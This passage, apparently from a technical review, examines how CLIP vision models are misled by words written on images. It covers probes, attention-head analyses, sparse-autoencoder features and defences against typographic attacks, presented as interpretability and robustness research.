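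The forgetting projection separates the word from the object less cleanly. A word on the photograph still lowers its score by ten points, compared with 24 for the full vector, and it scores six points below the full vector on photographs with no added word. Materzyńska and colleagues trained the two matrices separately, and the last term of the loss acts on each matrix alone. The two spaces therefore need not be orthogonal, and the forgetting projection isn't simply what remains after the spelling directions are removed.

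They trained both projections on typed text only. On their own photographs of objects with handwritten notes, CLIP still named the object correctly in 77.2% of cases with the forgetting projection, against 49.4% without it. They also used the projections to steer an image generator, which adjusts a picture until CLIP gives it a high similarity score with a prompt. Over 2,000 prompts, text-recognition software found the prompt written in the picture 55 percentage points more often with the spelling projection than with the forgetting one. Some traces of lettering remained with the forgetting projection.

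Azuma and Matsui ran the published forgetting projection on ten ordinary image datasets, and its average accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 61.6% for unmodified CLIP. Some of this loss might come from no longer being able to read. Cars often have a legible badge, for example, and accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. But accuracy also fell by 12 points on breeds of cats and dogs, where there is usually nothing to read. The projection discards half of the dimensions, and some of them must have helped recognise objects. So the word can be removed from the image vector, but this method removes other things too.

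### Where the written word enters the class token

The projections work on the finished image vector. Hufe and colleagues looked at the class token after every layer, in five OpenCLIP models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They used linear probes. If $h^{\ell}_{\text{cls}}$ is the state of the class token at layer $\ell$, a probe computes

$$\hat{y}_{\ell} = w^{\top} h^{\ell}_{\text{cls}} + b$$

with weights $w$ and offset $b$ fitted to labelled examples. The examples were their ImageNet-100 photographs with wrong class names drawn on them. At every layer, one probe learned to predict the object and another learned to predict the written word.

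The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the final layer in all five models. The object probe's accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. Information about the object seems to build up throughout the network, while information about the word appears late and almost at once.

The 99% figure is impressive, but the task is fairly easy, since the probe only has to tell apart 100 known words in three common fonts. Finding the right word among 20,000 is much harder, as Materzyńska and colleagues found. Also, a probe can only show that a linear classifier can extract the information, and CLIP itself might not use it.

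Hufe and colleagues also ran the probes between the attention and MLP steps of each layer. For both the word and the object, accuracy rose after the attention steps and tended to fall after the MLP steps. The rise is expected, because only attention can bring information from the patches to the class token. An MLP can only make information already in the class token easier or harder for a linear probe to find.

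A second measurement on ViT-B gave similar results. The researchers counted how many principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) were needed to explain 95% of the variance of the class token. The number generally rose after attention and fell after the MLP, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. However, the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 raised it, and the attention step in layer 11 lowered it sharply. The tendency of MLPs to remove information therefore holds mainly in the middle layers.

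Gandelsman and colleagues had already found signs that reading is concentrated in particular attention heads. They described each head in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 using a method called TextSpan. These heads write directly into the image vector, so their outputs can be compared with text vectors. TextSpan takes a head's outputs over many images and, from a large pool of sentences generated by ChatGPT, picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the outputs. It then subtracts that direction and repeats the search. For one head in the second-to-last layer, the top five sentences all had the form "A photo with the letter V", each with a different letter. Other heads yielded lists of colours, shapes, animals or numbers of people. The labels can only be as good as the pool of sentences, and a list of single letters doesn't show whether the head also recognises whole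 words.

### Heads that attend to text

To find the reading heads more systematically, Hufe and colleagues defined a Typographic Attention Score. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}(t)\, A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

Here $A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the class token's attention weight on patch $t$ of image $x$, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out the class token's attention to itself, so each image contributes the share of patch attention that falls on text. If a head's weights are 0.30 on a patch with text, 0.10 on a patch without text and 0.60 on the class token, the share is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

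The researchers computed the score on 10,000 photographs with little or no writing in them, to which they added text at the bottom centre. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text. The few that scored more than two standard deviations above the mean were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to climb only after those heads' layers. Because the text was always in the same place, a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also get a high score, so the score alone can't identify a reading head.

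There is better evidence for the top-scoring head in ViT-B, which is in layer 6. Hufe and colleagues measured how much of its attention went to image patches rather than the class token, using ImageNet-100 photographs with and without text added at random positions. The patches received more attention when text was added. A separate group of the original photographs also had high values, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in them. The head appears to attend to the patches when there is text to read and otherwise mostly to the class token, which adds little new information. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention in this way an attention sink.

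This suggested an experiment. Hufe and colleagues went down the ranking of heads and kept those whose removal made CLIP more accurate on attacked images, stopping before the accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. This left 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 heads in ViT-L. They then replaced the attention weights in these heads by

$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell} = \left[\,\alpha,\;\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}_{i,\ell}}{\|A^{*}_{i,\ell}\|}\,\right]$$

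The first entry is the class token's weight on itself, which the experimenter now sets. The rest are the weights on the patches, rescaled so that all the weights still add up to one. In the example above, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the two patch weights from 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.15 and 0.45. The head still attends to the patches in the same proportions, but it copies more from them.

The team varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the probabilities of the object's name and the written word. The probability of the written word fell with a larger $\alpha$ and rose with a smaller one. The fall was expected, because the team had selected these heads for improving CLIP's answers when removed, and at $\alpha = 1$ they pass nothing from the patches to the class token. But the selection didn't guarantee the rise. Making the heads attend more to the patches could have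 brought in more information about the object and helped the right answer. It strengthened the written word instead, so these heads mainly carry text. Removing them also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs by less than one point in every model.

The team that made the set of neon signs and billboards has since looked for reading heads in a different way. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, draw random directions $\mathbf{u}$ in the space of a head's outputs instead of training a dictionary to find meaningful ones. For each direction, they calculate how the head's output along $\mathbf{u}$ would change if the class token attended slightly more to patch $j$:

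$$\frac{\partial F(\mathbf{u})}{\partial s_{j}} = A_{j}\,\big(V_{j}(\mathbf{u}) - F(\mathbf{u})\big)$$

$s_j$ is the raw attention score of patch $j$ before the softmax, and $A_j$ is the resulting weight. $V_j(\mathbf{u})$ measures how strongly the patch points along $\mathbf{u}$, and $F(\mathbf{u})$ is the same quantity for the head's whole output. The result is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch has more of $\mathbf{u}$ than the average. Liu and colleagues compared the positive values on patches with text to those on other patches and averaged over the random directions. They selected 15 heads this way on ViT-H/14. Muting the selected heads improved accuracy under attack in all five model sizes.

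The score is an average over random directions, so it identifies heads, not individual features. Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of each network. The head with the highest Typographic Attention Score in ViT-B lies well before that, so the two methods must find partly different heads. Both methods help against the attack, which suggests the word reaches the class token in more than one place.

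### Images drawn from an attacked vector

Generating a picture from an image vector can also show what the vector contains. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) presented unCLIP, the system behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which includes a diffusion decoder trained to produce images from CLIP image vectors. They gave the decoder the vector for an image of a Granny Smith apple with an "iPod" note. CLIP assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, but the decoder drew apples and never drew an iPod.

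This is limited evidence that the object survives in the vector, because Ramesh and colleagues also give the decoder a noise image when making variations of a picture. They obtain it by running the decoder backwards on the original, and it holds whatever the vector lacks. They add fresh randomness during sampling, which weakens the noise image's influence, but the apple's shape or colour might still have come through it. The evidence also comes from a single photograph, apart from one of another apple whose "pizza" label barely affected CLIP.

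Words in a picture can change what the decoder draws. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Text*, typed words on 1,000 celebrity portraits and generated new images from them with unCLIP and three other CLIP-guided image generators. They then used CLIP to measure how similar each new image was to the typed word. For "hat", the average score with unCLIP rose from 17.2 to 23.8. Across the four generators, the average gain was 5.3 for nouns, 1.8 for verbs and 1.2 for adjectives. Very small lettering had no effect. CLIP would also give a high score to an image containing the letters H-A-T, so the increase doesn't prove that the generators drew hats, but the typed word clearly affected the new images. The vector of an attacked image seems to contain both the word and the pictured object, and the drawing can reflect either.

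### Why two separate signals still give a wrong answer

Even if CLIP represents the object and the word in different directions, it can still get the answer wrong because classification adds them back together. Here is an example with invented numbers.

Suppose there are four directions at right angles: pictured apple, written apple, pictured iPod and written iPod. CLIP's training matches a caption about apples to photographs of apples and also to pictures that contain the word, so the text vector for each class has a component along both of its directions, say 0.8 on pictured and 0.6 on written. An apple with an "iPod" note gives an image vector with 0.5 on pictured apple and 0.8 on written iPod.

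| | Apple pictured | Apple written | iPod pictured | iPod written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text vector for "apple" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Text vector for "iPod" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Image | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Without dividing by the vectors' lengths, which doesn't change the order, the score for apple is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the score for iPod is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. CLIP classifies the image as "iPod", although the image vector has no iPod pictured component. If we remove the two written directions, the scores are 0.40 and 0, and the classification is "apple". With these text vectors, CLIP chooses the written word whenever its strength is more than 4/3 of the object's, so a large note can change the classification when a small one doesn't.

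An object can get a probability near zero even when its signal in the image vector is strong, because OpenAI's released models multiply the cosine similarities by 100 before the softmax. In the example, the similarities are about 0.42 for apple and 0.51 for iPod, which give probabilities of 0.02% and 99.98%. By coincidence, Ramesh and colleagues report the same probabilities for their apple.

Changing the captions without changing the image should then help. Suppose both candidate captions mention the note: "the word iPod written over a picture of an apple" and "the word iPod written over a picture of an iPod". Both text vectors now have 0.6 on iPod written, and the scores are 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88 for apple and 0.48 for iPod. The written word adds 0.48 to both scores, so the difference comes from the pictured object.

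Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, tried captions of this sort on a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it, and CLIP chose correctly. They concluded that CLIP can almost avoid the attack if the captions are informative enough, and that its image network isn't at fault. Lemesle and colleagues got less encouraging results. When their captions named the word on each picture, which required knowing it in advance, the share of changed answers dropped from 74% to 35%. Some of the remaining changes may have nothing to do with reading, since the word was in the middle of the picture and covered part of it. CLIP's text network may also fail to properly distinguish "the word X over a picture of Y" from "the word Y over a picture of X".

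Azuma and Matsui's defence also changes only the text vector, but it doesn't need to know the written word. They insert one trained word vector before the class name in every caption, so that the caption for a dog still matches a photograph of a dog but no longer matches the written word "dog". In the example, this would move the text vector's weight from written to pictured. Neither of CLIP's networks changes, so the image vectors stay the same. On three sets of photographs with real notes and tags, average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. For the images that CLIP now got right, the image vector must already have contained information about the object.

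The example simplifies CLIP by putting the written and pictured directions exactly at right angles, so a picture of the word "iPod" would have no similarity to a photograph of an iPod. In their first test, Materzyńska and colleagues found that such pairs match well above chance in CLIP. Removing a real written direction would therefore also remove a little of CLIP's representation of the object the word names.

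## Which features do dictionaries trained on whole CLIP layers devote to text in images?

If a written word and a pictured object mostly move CLIP's image vector in different directions, a sparse autoencoder could learn separate features for them without supervision. To check this, one can train a dictionary on a layer's full output and look for features that respond to text. Dreyer and colleagues have done this in the most detail.

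### The dictionary of the last layer

Dreyer and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the output of the last transformer block, using ImageNet images. Little happens to the class token after this block, so a feature's effect on the answer is fairly easy to calculate. The loss compared each token with its reconstruction after scaling both to length one, and gave the class token as much weight as all the patch tokens together. After training, they used the dictionary only for the class token. None of the models were OpenAI's; the ViT-L/14, for example, was trained on DataComp-XL, a public collection of captioned web images.

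For this ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images, and the researchers left out the rest because they had too few images to judge them by. They labeled features with class names from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and found 5,363 different labels. Principal components of the same activations gave fewer than 500, partly because a vector with 1,024 coordinates has only 1,024 principal components to label. Larger models had more varied features, and ViT-H/14 had over 20% more distinct labels than ViT-B/16.

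### Do a feature's strongest images look alike?

Nobody can inspect 17,455 features by eye, so Dreyer and colleagues used a clarity score. The score comes from an earlier study by much the same group, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. One takes the $n$ images that activate a feature most, here 20, and runs them through a second model to get vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

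$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

The score is 1 if the second model, a small and fairly recent relative of CLIP called Mobile-CLIP-S2, gives all n images vectors in the same direction, and it can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$. In the SemanticLens study, over 200 paid online participants judged sets of images, and their judgements had a correlation above 0.74 with the computed scores.

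Clarity is a poor guide to features that involve text. Suppose a combined feature's 20 strongest images are ten photographs of spiders and ten pictures of the word "spider", and that two images of the same sort have a similarity of 0.8, while a photograph and a word have 0.3. Of the 190 pairs, 90 score 0.8 and 100 score 0.3, so the clarity, which is their average, is 0.54. Dreyer and colleagues call 0.6 and above high and under 0.4 low, so this feature would count as neither, although it responds to a single concept. A script detector whose strongest images show different words on unrelated objects might score lower still.

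Most features in ViT-L/14 had low clarity. Clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with a feature's average activation on its 20 strongest images, so the features that fire hardest are usually the easiest to understand. Clarity also rose with how often a feature fired, but this correlation was weaker. The positive relation is a little surprising, because people usually expect rarer features to be more specific and interpretable.

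### Captions, watermarks and the letter O

To find features that nobody had expected, Dreyer and colleagues kept those with an average activation above 3.0 on their 20 strongest images and then looked for ones that matched no ImageNet-21k class name well. Many of these responded to a style or a type of picture, such as clip art or scenes from video games. Several involved text:

- Feature 1149 fires on captions printed in the image.
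- Feature 5581 fires on watermarks.
- Feature 9941 fires on the character O or 0.
- Feature 4968 fires on the branding of electronic goods.
- Feature 9117 fires on car logos.

The caption and watermark features look like script detectors, since the images that activate them most strongly share lettering but no particular word. The O/0 feature is narrower, but it responds to a shape that can be either a letter or a digit, so it need not have anything to do with meaning. The brand features are the most likely of the five to be combined features, because a car's badge is partly writing and partly a picture, and it nearly always appears on a car.

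These descriptions are based on the images that activate each feature most. Without a test on pictures of single words, like the one Goh and colleagues ran on neurons, we don't know whether feature 1149 fires equally for every word or whether feature 9117 would fire for a car maker's name typed on a white background.

The researchers' search method is also good at finding script detectors but bad at finding word features and combined features. A feature that fires on both photographs of spiders and the word "spider" would probably match the class name "spider" well, so the filter would drop it as expected.

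A watermark feature isn't evidence that a model can read. In their SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues searched for "watermark" in a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's images and class labels, without captions. They found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a photograph. One of these neurons contributed to the network's scores for the classes "ox", "Lakeland terrier" and "bulletproof vest", presumably because some training photographs of them had watermarks.

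### Two dictionaries from 2024

Earlier dictionaries, trained mostly for exploration, already included features related to text. One dictionary, trained on the class token of a large CLIP vision transformer, had a feature for Italy. Its sixteen strongest images included a picture of Italian writing and a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it", Italy's internet domain, although a single watermark could be a coincidence. An image optimised to activate the same dictionary's tennis feature contained the letters "ATP", the initials of the men's professional tennis association. These features resemble the region neurons that Goh and colleagues found in the ResNet, which also responded to both scenes and words.

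*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) trained a much larger dictionary, with 163,840 features, on the final image vectors from a ViT-bigG/14 for 1.4 million ImageNet images. Only 35% of the features ever fired. To see what a feature does, Daujotas added it to the vector of a plain template picture at 7.5 times its highest natural activation, then used an image generator to draw the result. In a random sample of 200 features, 88% of the drawings clearly showed the feature's effect. Features for text and for fine compression artifacts were among the exceptions, and their drawings stayed close to the template.

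This may be because the generator does not respond to the directions that CLIP uses for lettering, or because the dictionary's text features record only that lettering is present, which gives the generator nothing specific to draw. The typed words in Cheng and colleagues' portraits did affect what CLIP-guided generators drew, which favours the second explanation, but those were different generators and the words were in the picture itself.

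### Which features matter for an answer?

A feature can fire strongly on an image without affecting its classification. The estimate that Dreyer and colleagues use to check this, activation times gradient, takes four steps:

1. Run the image through CLIP and use the dictionary to write the class token as a sum of features with activations $a_j$.
2. Compute $y$, the cosine similarity of the image vector with the text vector for the class name.
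3. Work backwards through the calculation to get the gradient $\partial y/\partial a_j$, which is how fast the similarity changes as feature $j$ gets stronger.
4. Multiply the gradient by the activation.

The product approximates the fall in similarity that would result from ablating the feature:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

One backward pass gives the estimate for all the features at once. Dreyer and colleagues also worked out what it amounts to for a feature of the last layer, ignoring a small offset in the normalisation:

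$$R_j \;\approx\; a_j\, c_j\,\Big(\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\Big)$$

Here $v_j$ is the feature's direction after the final normalisation and matrix, $t$ is the text vector, $x$ is the image vector, and $c_j$ is a positive scaling factor. The first cosine measures how well the feature matches the class name. Researchers often use it alone and call it the Logit Lens. The second term is there because cosine similarity ignores length. Strengthening a feature that already dominates the image vector hardly turns that vector, and strengthening a feature unrelated to the class name turns the image vector away from the text vector.

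The earlier example of an apple with an "iPod" note shows both effects. The image vector had 0.5 on pictured apple and 0.8 on written iPod. If the dictionary has a feature for the written word, that feature's relevance to the two class names is as follows.

| Class name | Similarity with the word | Similarity after ablating the word | Actual fall | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
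| apple | 0.42 | 0.80 | −0.38 | −0.30 |

Logit Lens would give the written word a score of zero for "apple", since the two directions are at right angles. The gradient correctly gives it a negative score, because the word moves the image vector away from the apple. But the gradient greatly underestimates how much the "iPod" score depends on the word, because it describes only small changes and here the word makes up most of the vector. In real images up to 64 features contribute to the vector, so the error should usually be smaller, though one feature might dominate in an attack with a large, legible word.

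Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes by setting the ten highest-scoring features to zero, one after another. The similarity fell faster than when they ranked features by Logit Lens or activation. Ranking by Logit Lens multiplied by activation worked about as well as the estimate for removing features but often less well for adding them back. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the correct class or even counted against it. So a watermark feature that fires strongly may not influence the answer.

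### Typography among the failures

The relevance scores also give a way to find mistakes. Dreyer and colleagues took every fifth ImageNet training image, about 200 per class, and ran them through ViT-B/16. For each class they computed the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j$ of every feature's relevance on the images that belong to it. Then they collected images from other classes that had nevertheless scored high for the class name, and computed

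$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j}$$

for the features on those images. If $z$ was above 3 and the feature had fired at least ten times, they flagged it and a person looked at the images. For the class "crane", for instance, this would flag a feature for construction machinery if the class's own photographs show birds.

A threshold of 3 picks out very rare events when values follow a bell curve, but a sparse feature's relevance is zero on most images. If a feature has the same relevance whenever it fires, it exceeds the threshold on an image from another class when it fires there and on fewer than a tenth of the class's own images. The test is therefore closer to a check for features that are unusual for the class than for features with extreme influence. That's reasonable for a first screening, as long as someone checks the results.

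The search found 232 failures:

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Other misleading cues in the images | 57 |
| Text in the image | 21 |

The text in these 21 cases was already in the photographs, and nobody had designed it to fool a model, so typographic errors happen without an attacker. Their 9% share depends on how much legible text ImageNet contains, so it isn't an estimate of how often they would happen elsewhere.

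The researchers then used the images behind each failure as distractors and tested whether other CLIP models could tell them from real members of the class. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real member scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On typography and ambiguous words, linear classifiers trained on the image vectors did much better than comparison with class names. This fits the other evidence that the image vector contains information that comparison with a class name doesn't use. Comparison with class names did better on the misleading visual cues.

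Larger models did better overall, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Westerhoff and colleagues' finding that size alone doesn't protect a model from handwritten notes. The ViT-H/14 was trained on different data from the ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, and the researchers chose the failures from ViT-B/16's mistakes, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

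Changing the captions helped too. Dreyer and colleagues tried averaging the text vectors of three phrasings, such as "an image of a crane", and replacing the short names with ImageNet's full class descriptions. The table gives the change in AUROC in percentage points.

| Type of failure | Several phrasings | Full description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | +6.3 | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| Several meanings | +2.0 | +13.5 | +15.1 |
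| Compound nouns | −0.1 | +6.0 | +5.5 |
| Other misleading cues | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The standard errors for text in the image are 3 to 4 points. Each change alone improves the result by less than two standard errors, so only the combined gain is convincing. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the written word matches a smaller share of the characters in a longer caption. The phrase "an image of a" may instead move the text vector towards pictured objects and away from written names, which is roughly what Azuma and Matsui trained their inserted word to do. The data can't distinguish the two explanations.

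### ImageNet is a poor place to learn words

A dictionary can only learn features that help reconstruct its training images. ImageNet's photographs were chosen to show objects, and the text in them is mostly there by accident. *Mark My Words* (2023) shows examples of watermarked training images and tests how 20 models trained on ImageNet respond to added watermarks. The models' class outputs distinguished watermarked images from clean ones much better when the watermarks were Chinese characters than when they were Latin characters, Hindi characters or numerals. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports that watermarks seem much more common in the "Granny Smith" class than in others, and that a classifier had learned to treat text as a sign of a Granny Smith apple.

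The dictionary unsurprisingly learned features for captions, watermarks and logos, the kinds of text that ImageNet has. It is less likely to have learned features for single words. With at most 64 features active on each of 1.28 million images, the average feature can fire on about 2,700 of them. Few words can be legible in that many ImageNet photographs, and a feature for a word that appears in only a dozen would hardly reduce the training error. If the dictionary has no feature for "pizza" and someone writes the word on an apple, it must reconstruct the word's effect from features learned for other things or leave it in the error term.

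The lack of word features in such a dictionary is therefore weak evidence about CLIP itself, which learned from web images that contain far more writing than the dictionary's training images. The dictionary shows that CLIP's last layer carries information about whether an image contains text, but finding out how finely the layer distinguishes words would require a dictionary trained on images full of text. Joseph and colleagues report features in ViT-B/32 that fire on typographic images. Other researchers, such as Liu and colleagues, have moved from training dictionaries on whole layers to training a separate one for each attention head.

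### Labels from a model that reads

The other problem is with the labels. To label feature $j$, Dreyer and colleagues averaged Mobile-CLIP-S2's vectors for its strongest images to get $\bar{x}_j$, and compared the average with the text vector $t$ of every candidate name:

$$s_j(t) = \cos(\bar{x}_j, t) - \cos(\bar{x}_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

The second term subtracts the similarity to an empty caption, to remove the similarity that any text would have. The name with the highest score becomes the label.

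Mobile-CLIP-S2 also learned from captioned images, so it can probably read text in images. If a feature's strongest images all contain the printed word "spider", their average vector may well be closest to the text "spider". The feature would then get the same label as a feature for the animal, or one for both the word and the animal. The automatic labels, and therefore the count of 5,363 distinct labels, don't separate these cases. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that misleading correlations and ambiguous language may affect their labelling model, but they don't discuss whether it reads text in images.

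Using a different labelling method may not help. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations across a set of images with CLIP's similarity between those images and each candidate name. They accept that their results depend on its reliability. When they scored the same dictionary with seven different models, the average match between features and names ranged from 0.154 to 0.220. Their improved dictionary scored higher with all seven, which supports their comparison. But all seven models had learned from images paired with text, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors caused by reading words in the images.

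A model that doesn't use text in images would be a better check. *SwordBench* (2026) laid misleading words over ImageNet photographs in transparent lettering and found that the accuracy of DINOv2, an image network trained without any text, did not drop. Its explanation is that models trained with captions, such as CLIP, learn to use text in images and DINOv2 does not. DINOv2 can't supply names for features, but it can compare images, and the SemanticLens study tried it, among other models, for this. One could compute each feature's clarity with both DINOv2 and a CLIP model. If the images that activate a feature most strongly are similar according to CLIP but not DINOv2, the similarity may come from the text in them.

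## Do dictionaries built for each attention head sort reading from seeing?

A dictionary trained on a whole layer can combine the outputs of several attention heads into one feature. If one head in CLIP carries information about pictured spiders and another about the written word "spider", the dictionary may merge the two, because CLIP's training ties both to the same captions. Liu and colleagues, who made the ImageNet-100-Text-D images, tried to prevent this by training dictionaries in which every feature belongs to a single head.

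### One encoder for each head

In ViT-B/16, each attention layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers for every token. The layer joins a token's numbers into a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of 768 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix $W^O$, and adds the result, $\mathbf{o}$, to the residual stream.

An ordinary encoder takes in all 768 numbers at once. Liu and colleagues gave each head $i$ its own encoder $W_i$, which takes only that head's output $\mathbf{x}_i$, and used one decoder for all the heads:

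$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(\text{Concat}(W_1\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,W_h\mathbf{x}_h) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{o}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature activations. The function $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared difference between the prediction $\hat{\mathbf{o}}$ and the true output $\mathbf{o}$. A model that predicts a later activation instead of reconstructing its own input is called a transcoder. This one differs little from a sparse autoencoder, because $\mathbf{o}$ is only $\mathbf{x}$ multiplied by a fixed matrix.

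Each head gets 16 times as many features as it has output dimensions, which makes 1,024 per head and 12,288 per layer in ViT-B/16. The 128 active features can come from any of the heads. The average is about 11 per head, but one head could have many more than another.

The researchers trained the dictionaries on ImageNet photographs for 30 rounds, each using a random tenth of the training set. They did this for every layer in the last fifth of each of the five OpenCLIP models, which is two layers in ViT-B/16 and 29 across all five. They chose late layers partly because the outputs of heads in the same layer become less similar towards the end of the network.

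The design rests on the researchers' stated assumption that CLIP divides the work between heads, so that an object's appearance and its written name pass through different ones. If that is true, a feature that draws on one head can't mix the two. But if a single head carries both, one of its features can still fire for both, so the dictionary separates reading from seeing only as far as CLIP's heads already do.

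### A score for dependence on text

Attention weights show where a head attends but not what it copies from there. The Typographic Attention Score of Hufe and colleagues uses only the weights. Liu and colleagues derived a score from the gradient of a feature to also account for the copied content.

Take one head at the class token and one feature with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$. Token $j$ has attention weight $a_j$ and value vector $\mathbf{v}_j$, which is the transformed copy that the head takes from it. The head's output is the weighted sum of these copies, so the feature's input is

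$$b = \sum_j a_j\, g_j, \qquad g_j = \mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

The number $g_j$ says how strongly token $j$ would drive the feature if the head attended to nothing else. The weights come from raw attention scores $s_j$ through a softmax, so they always add up to one, and raising one score lowers all the other weights:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = -a_j a_k \quad (k\neq j)$$

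Putting these into the sum gives

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} a_j a_k\, g_k = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

Liu and colleagues had earlier used the same formula with random directions in place of $\mathbf{w}$. The weight $a_j$ makes the gradient small for patches that the head barely attends to, however well their content matches the feature. The difference $g_j - b$ is positive only if the patch drives the feature more than the head's current mixture of tokens does. The gradients add up to zero over all the tokens, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. So unless all the gradients are zero, some are negative, and the researchers ignore those.

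If $M$ is the set of patches with text and $M'$ is the set of all other patches, leaving out the class token, the Text Attribution Score (TAS) and its normalised form are

$$\text{TAS}(M) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}\Big), \qquad \text{nTAS} = \frac{\text{TAS}(M)}{\text{TAS}(M)+\text{TAS}(M')}$$

Dividing by the number of patches matters because the text covers only a small part of the image. The normalised score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the average text patch supports the feature as much as the average non-text patch.

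In this example, which uses invented numbers, a head attends to the class token with weight 0.60, one text patch with weight 0.30 and one photograph patch with weight 0.10.

| Token | Weight | Feature A: $g_j$ | Feature A: gradient | Feature B: $g_j$ | Feature B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.60 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Text patch | 0.30 | 2 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Photograph patch | 0.10 | 1 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.18 |

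Feature A scores 0.39 / 0.42, or 0.93, and feature B scores 0. A score based only on this head's attention would be 75% for both features, even though feature B gets nothing from the text.

The researchers add the text themselves so that they know where it is. They squeeze a photograph to 80% of its height or width and print a word in the freed strip, which is at the top, bottom, left or right at random, so the word never covers the object. A head's score is the average over its features and over many such images.

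They also calculated each feature's clarity score, the average similarity of its top images, without adding any text to the images, and averaged the scores over each head's features. They expected low clarity in heads that respond to text, because the top images for a lettering feature should have nothing in common except the lettering. They counted a head as a text head if its clarity was more than one standard deviation below its layer's mean, or if its nTAS was above that mean by more than a threshold chosen on a small set of synthetic attacks. They left the heads in the middle out of both groups.

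### Text heads and object heads

The table shows a few of the features that Liu and colleagues give as examples. Layers and heads count from zero.

| Model | Text feature from | nTAS | Clarity | Object feature from | nTAS | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | layer 10, head 7 | 0.92 | 0.23 | layer 10, head 4 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| ViT-L/14 | layer 23, head 13 | 0.95 | 0.33 | layer 22, head 6 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
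| ViT-H/14 | layer 28, head 0 | 0.97 | 0.25 | layer 31, head 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | layer 41, head 6 | 0.99 | 0.28 | layer 43, head 4 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The text features fire on product labels, book titles, engraved plaques and stock-photo watermarks, in images that are otherwise unrelated. The top images for each object feature closely resemble one another, showing mallards or film cameras, for example. When the researchers mapped the gradient onto ordinary photographs with no added text, the text features' attribution fell on lettering already in the scene, and the object features' attribution fell on the object.

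The researchers picked the text features for high nTAS and the object features for low nTAS and high clarity, so the table exaggerates how cleanly typical features divide into text and object features. The gradient maps are better evidence, because they calculated nTAS on printed strips and the same features then picked out lettering that happened to be in photographs.

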